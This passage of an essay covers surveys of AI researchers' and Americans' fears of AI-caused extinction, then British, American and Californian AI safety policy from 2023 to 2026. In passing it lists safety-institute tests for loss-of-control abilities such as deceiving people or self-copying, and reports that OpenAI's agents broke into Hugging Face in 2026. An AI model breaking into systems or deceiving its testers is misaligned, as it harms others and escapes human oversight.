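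The median researcher therefore gave the same small but far from negligible chance of disaster a year after ChatGPT as six years before it. This is surprising, because ChatGPT changed researchers' minds about how soon advanced AI would arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 they brought forward their expected dates for human-level performance by 13 to 48 years, depending on the wording.

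The median later doubled from 5% to 10%, but a modest shift among researchers near the middle would be enough to produce that change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. Between 38% and 51% did so in 2023, depending on the version of the question, and 51% did in the 2024 survey.

The mean in 2024 was 18.3%, much higher than the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

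### Who answers, and what the answers mean

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had never opened the survey. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

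Grace answers the criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and her team paid participants so that it would not hear only from enthusiasts. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. The result therefore cannot have come from surveying too many committed safety researchers.

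She is defending her own work, but this seems to me a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey.

If people who have barely considered the question give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may be partly a stock answer for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Wording has a large effect too. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042 but the automation of all occupations only by 2098, as Portfolio notes. The two events are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

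### Concern and priority

A person can call extinction a concern when a pollster raises it and otherwise hardly think about it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

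O'Donovan and his colleagues wanted to correct what they see as an excessive focus on speculative dangers, and they criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. The comparable figure for AI Impacts' 2024 survey is 8%.

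The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also looks larger next to the other answers, since only 11% of researchers named even the most common worry.

AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers similarly. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. In 2016, 48% said society should give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and by 2024, 72% wanted more safety research. But respondents were evenly split on speed, with 34% preferring faster AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferring slower progress.

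The public was also more worried about other problems. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about several possible causes of human extinction, at least four causes concerned more people than AI did. In a later YouGov poll about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

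### Whether the concern lasted

Overall concern stayed steady in Pew's series because changes among younger and older adults almost cancelled out. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that between 2023 and 2026 the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found that the share of young adults who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

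Much of the newer worry is about jobs. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

Fear of extinction followed a different course. YouGov asked the same question several times:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
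|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov asked 20,810 people in April 2023 and repeated the question with 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs reported the low point of late 2024, from a sample of 1,110, and YouGov reported the recovery in 2025. The share of people who were concerned seems to have fallen by about a fifth between April 2023 and the end of 2024, either because people stopped worrying or because the later sample included less worried people. Most of that decline had reversed within months.

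News coverage had meanwhile turned away from extinction. According to a September 2026 *Bloomberg* article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, most attention went to AI's economic promise and risks for about two years. The article says fear of extinction returned to public debate only in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew's latest interviews ended two weeks before that attack, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

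All these polls are American. Across the countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

### What the timing says about the cause

The two obvious explanations for the rise are the warnings from well-known people and the arrival of a product that anyone could try. They overlapped for most of 2023, but in earlier periods Americans had only one of them.

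When Monmouth University polled Americans in the spring of 2015, Musk and Hawking had already warned about AI and the Puerto Rico open letter was less than three months old, but the public had nothing like ChatGPT. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, while 44% were worried that it could threaten human existence. Even among people who had heard nothing, 47% were worried, so much of the fear must have come from somewhere other than the latest news. The poll suggests that warnings alone did not bring the subject to most people's attention. It cannot show how much worry the warnings added, because there is no earlier result for the same question. On a broader question, 39% of Americans in 1987 expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015.

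ChatGPT reached the public before the main warnings about AI in spring 2023. Pew began a survey in December 2022, 12 days after ChatGPT's release, and found concern almost unchanged from a year earlier. In late January, Monmouth found that 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, and that a majority were worried about AI's risk to human existence. The pause letter came two months later, so the spring warnings cannot have created this majority. But Monmouth's previous poll on the question was eight years earlier, and the increase could have come at any time in between.

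From March 2023 Americans had both the warnings and the product, and by August Pew's measure of concern was 14 points higher than in December 2022. The rise fits the idea that the two reinforced each other, but it fits either explanation alone just as well, because Pew took no reading between December and August and the rise may have come before or after the pause letter.

YouGov's first poll, on 3 April, came within days of the pause letter's publication. Hinton then left Google and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, yet YouGov found slightly less concern about extinction in November than in April. Either the warnings had already had their effect by the first poll, or the later ones had little lasting influence on the public.

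Data since then are evidence against the idea that using AI is enough to make people worry. Chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), while Pew's measure of concern barely changed. Fear of extinction dipped in 2024, when the warnings were less prominent, which suggests that the warnings did matter. But that fear had recovered by June 2025, a year before the warnings made headlines again.

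In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, at least immediately after reading. Experiments like these cannot show how much of the rise in concern in 2023 came from such headlines.

Comparing dates also cannot fully separate the two causes, because ChatGPT helped to produce the warnings. Bengio changed his mind after using it, and its success set off the race that the pause letter was meant to stop. It probably also made people more willing to believe the warnings. A better study would follow the same people over time and record when each first used a chatbot and when each first heard that AI might cause human extinction.

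## How governments took up AI safety in 2023 and 2024

At the start of 2023 no government had a body for testing the most capable AI models. A year later Britain and the United States each had one, and 28 countries, including China, had agreed in writing that such models could cause catastrophic harm. Many of the people behind these steps came from the small research field that had formed since 2014.

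### Britain's taskforce

On 24 April 2023 the UK Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large system, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. The plan mostly aimed at economic growth. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption of AI, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services. They valued safety largely because people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. Evaluating and reducing risks became the taskforce's purpose later, although the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* claimed that its purpose had "always been the same".

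The emphasis changed over the next five months. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the dangers they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the extinction statement. In June the government named Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, reporting directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times that spring for slowing the race to "God-like AI". On 7 September ministers renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk.

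When Hogarth arrived, his department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of such experience. The total rose from 3 years in June to more than 50 in early September, 150 by the end of October (Hogarth, 2023) and 168 in January 2024, when the team had 23 technical researchers. These figures show how quickly a government could hire in a field where companies paid far more, though they don't measure the quality of the team's work.

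The taskforce's first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Redwood Research, a Californian safety group. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, two national security officials and a family doctor. The taskforce's partners included the evaluation team that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects.

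Later appointments also drew on the company safety teams. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and led a safety team at DeepMind, would become a research director. Jade Leung had already joined from OpenAI. In October, Hogarth had announced Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias, as a research director, but he now said she would no longer hold the post, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of research on AI's effects on society.

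### Bletchley and the first institute

Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good and Alan Turing had broken codes during the Second World War. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union first noted AI's "enormous global opportunities", then warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. The declaration committed them to further talks and research but imposed no rules.

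The second day produced a more practical agreement, in which AI companies said they would work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the session's participants as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not listed. Testing a model involves access to commercial and military secrets, so an agreement on testing was likely to attract a smaller group than a general statement of concern.

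Governments at the summit also commissioned a report, led by Bengio, on what scientists knew about advanced AI. Like the United Nations' reports on climate change, it would review existing research without recommending policies. By February 2024, advisers from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations had met to discuss it.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the summit's last day. Its mission, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. (DSIT is the government's science and technology department.) The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted Good in her foreword on why it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. The institute would test models, do its own safety research and share information between companies and governments. It would look for four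 kinds of danger:

- help with crime, cyber attacks or the making of weapons;
- harm to society, including bias and manipulation;
- safeguards that users can break;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or making copies of itself.

DSIT argued that government should test AI models because companies could not credibly evaluate their own models and some tests require secret knowledge. An outside researcher can ask a model how to make a chemical weapon, but may lack the knowledge to tell whether the answer would work, or the permission to find out.

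The institute had no power to compel anyone, so it depended on companies to hand over their models. DSIT wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that testing before release had begun, but in April Politico found that several leading developers were still not giving the institute early access. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

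### Washington's first steps

The US Congress took up the subject on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. He also wanted independent audits, and said the rules should not burden small companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested he might have meant its effect on jobs. In July Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei explained the larger dangers to the same subcommittee. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing law in September, but Congress never passed it.

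On 21 July 2023, without waiting for legislation, President Biden's White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers before release, to share what they learned about risks, to protect the models from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the signatories on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was about half of the available points overall, and 17% for protecting models from theft. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the second figure may understate what they did, but outsiders cannot check.

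Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first legal duty. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, and report how it protected the model and what its safety tests had found. No model then on sale reached that threshold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of it. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. Much of its text was about discrimination, privacy and jobs.

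Two days later, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported from Bletchley. The government placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had promised. In April 2024 Christiano became its head of AI safety, and in August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a model from each company before release.

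### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would say at what point a model's risks became "intolerable", how it would keep them below that point, and that it would not develop or release a model if it could not.

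This promise was more demanding than the Bletchley declaration because it described a situation in which a company would stop. But, as with the earlier frameworks, each company judged its own compliance. Early in 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, up from three when the summit opened. The commitments therefore worked well at getting companies to publish policies, but nobody could tell from the documents alone whether a company would keep its word when that was expensive.

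Governments meeting in Seoul also agreed to link their safety institutes. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others were founding their own, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November.

### California's SB 1047

The hardest fight over binding rules was in California, where many of the leading companies are based. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of those models.

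A developer of such a model would have to:

- write and follow a plan for preventing "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyber attack;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control;
- hire an independent auditor each year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- let employees warn the authorities without punishment.

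The state's attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. Wiener weakened the bill in August after talks with Anthropic and others. He dropped a proposed new agency and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for careless practice before harm had occurred or become imminent.

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some whose employers opposed it. Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that rules about national security should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers out of California.

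Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the bill would hurt universities and small companies that build on openly released models. She worried that developers might stop releasing models if they could be held liable for what strangers did with modified copies. The bill's $100 million threshold did not address this concern, which was about what large developers would stop sharing. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Critics also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who supported the bill, had co-founded an AI safety testing firm that might gain business from it. He gave up his shares in the firm.

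California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, so a chatbot for simple tasks could be covered while a small model that made decisions about the electricity grid was not. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security.

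Newsom's point about size soon looked stronger. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's model used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴*

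That is about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. But the example supports lowering or updating the threshold, which the bill let a state board do from 2027. It does not justify having no rules in the meantime for the largest models, which were still the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

### Advisers, fellows and their donors

Safety researchers had influence because governments needed expertise that few other people had. Ministers and senators therefore depended on a small group of people who shared friends, employers and donors, and journalists soon began to trace these connections.

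In Britain the complaints were about conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak and was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, reported that his company, Entrepreneur First, had recently raised £130 million from investors including two of DeepMind's founders. Byline Times (2023) asked the government whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer. It also noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy advised the research centre Christiano had founded, whose evaluators were working with the taskforce. The taskforce said its appointments followed the department's normal rules on conflicts. Such ties would have been more dangerous in a regulator, but advisers could still influence which risks the government studied and which companies'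 tests it relied on.

In Washington the criticism centred on staff paid by outside funders. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Senator Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies now.

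Most of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped start the think tank CSET, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, and then they and the host offices choose each other. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year for one or two years and hopes they will stay in government afterwards. Open Philanthropy set up the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class.

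Zwetsloot answered that Horizon took no policy positions, let hosts decide what fellows worked on, and refused money from donors who wanted a particular outcome. One early fellow had helped to run a programme of free Covid tests. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. According to the same article, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

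These are good answers to the charge that a donor dictated policy, but weaker answers to the charge that it chose the subject. Open Philanthropy did not have to instruct the fellows to influence which subjects got attention. By paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology, it made an office more likely to have someone who thought about those risks and less likely to have someone who had spent a career on discrimination or labour law. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies present harms, similarly complains that the movements concerned with the far future get "outsized resources".

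Companies spent far more. By Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft paid nearly $69 million to lobby the federal government in 2022, though that total covers lobbying on all subjects. A fellow working in a senator's office may still have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist.

The think tank RAND may have had a more direct effect. The Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and formerly CSET's first director, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and the coming executive order. The Daily Beast, in a hostile commentary, wrote that RAND had "heavily shaped" the order and had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. Heads of think tanks have an incentive to claim influence, and the order's long passages on civil rights and workers must have had other sources. RAND's influence is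 most plausible in the parts on powerful models and biological risk, where it had experts and few others did.

In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a broader version of the charge, claiming that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy said that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's benefits as well as its risks. The poll does not show that donors caused the difference. When Ipsos asked a nearly identical question before ChatGPT existed, the figures were 78% and 35%. The gap was therefore almost as large before the warnings of 2023, and the American share had since risen slightly.

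### Did large companies want the rules?

Other critics thought the companies were using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt their rivals, a practice economists call regulatory capture. A large company could easily afford a licence, but having to get one could stop a start-up or an open-source project altogether. In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused some of Meta's competitors of attempting regulatory capture, and Andrew Ng said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Meta had its own interest in avoiding such rules, but its competitors did have the incentive LeCun described.

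SB 1047 was the best test of this theory, and most of the evidence from it was against the theory. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the companies that critics suspected of wanting regulation would have carried almost all its direct costs. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic supported it only weakly, after asking for changes. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union in 2022 to loosen its planned AI Act. *Time* revealed this a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency.

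A more limited version of the charge still holds, which is that a company can sincerely want some regulation and still prefer the kind that suits it. The licences Altman proposed would have kept newcomers out without making OpenAI liable for harm, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits. Large companies also liked voluntary commitments, which let them appear responsible with little effort. To settle the question, a researcher would need the companies' private lobbying papers on several proposals, to check whether the companies pressed for duties that small rivals could not meet and resisted duties that fell on themselves.

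### What lasted

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. At the next summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The word "safety" had once made the field's concerns respectable, but by 2025 "security" was easier to defend to governments that wanted growth.

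Britain's AI Security Institute, whose website now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, still has no power to stop an AI model's release. A government update in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

Binding rules have come from California, New York and the European Union. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It made much of what companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty, but left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act already places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, though the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

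The US government still relies mostly on promises from technology companies. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.
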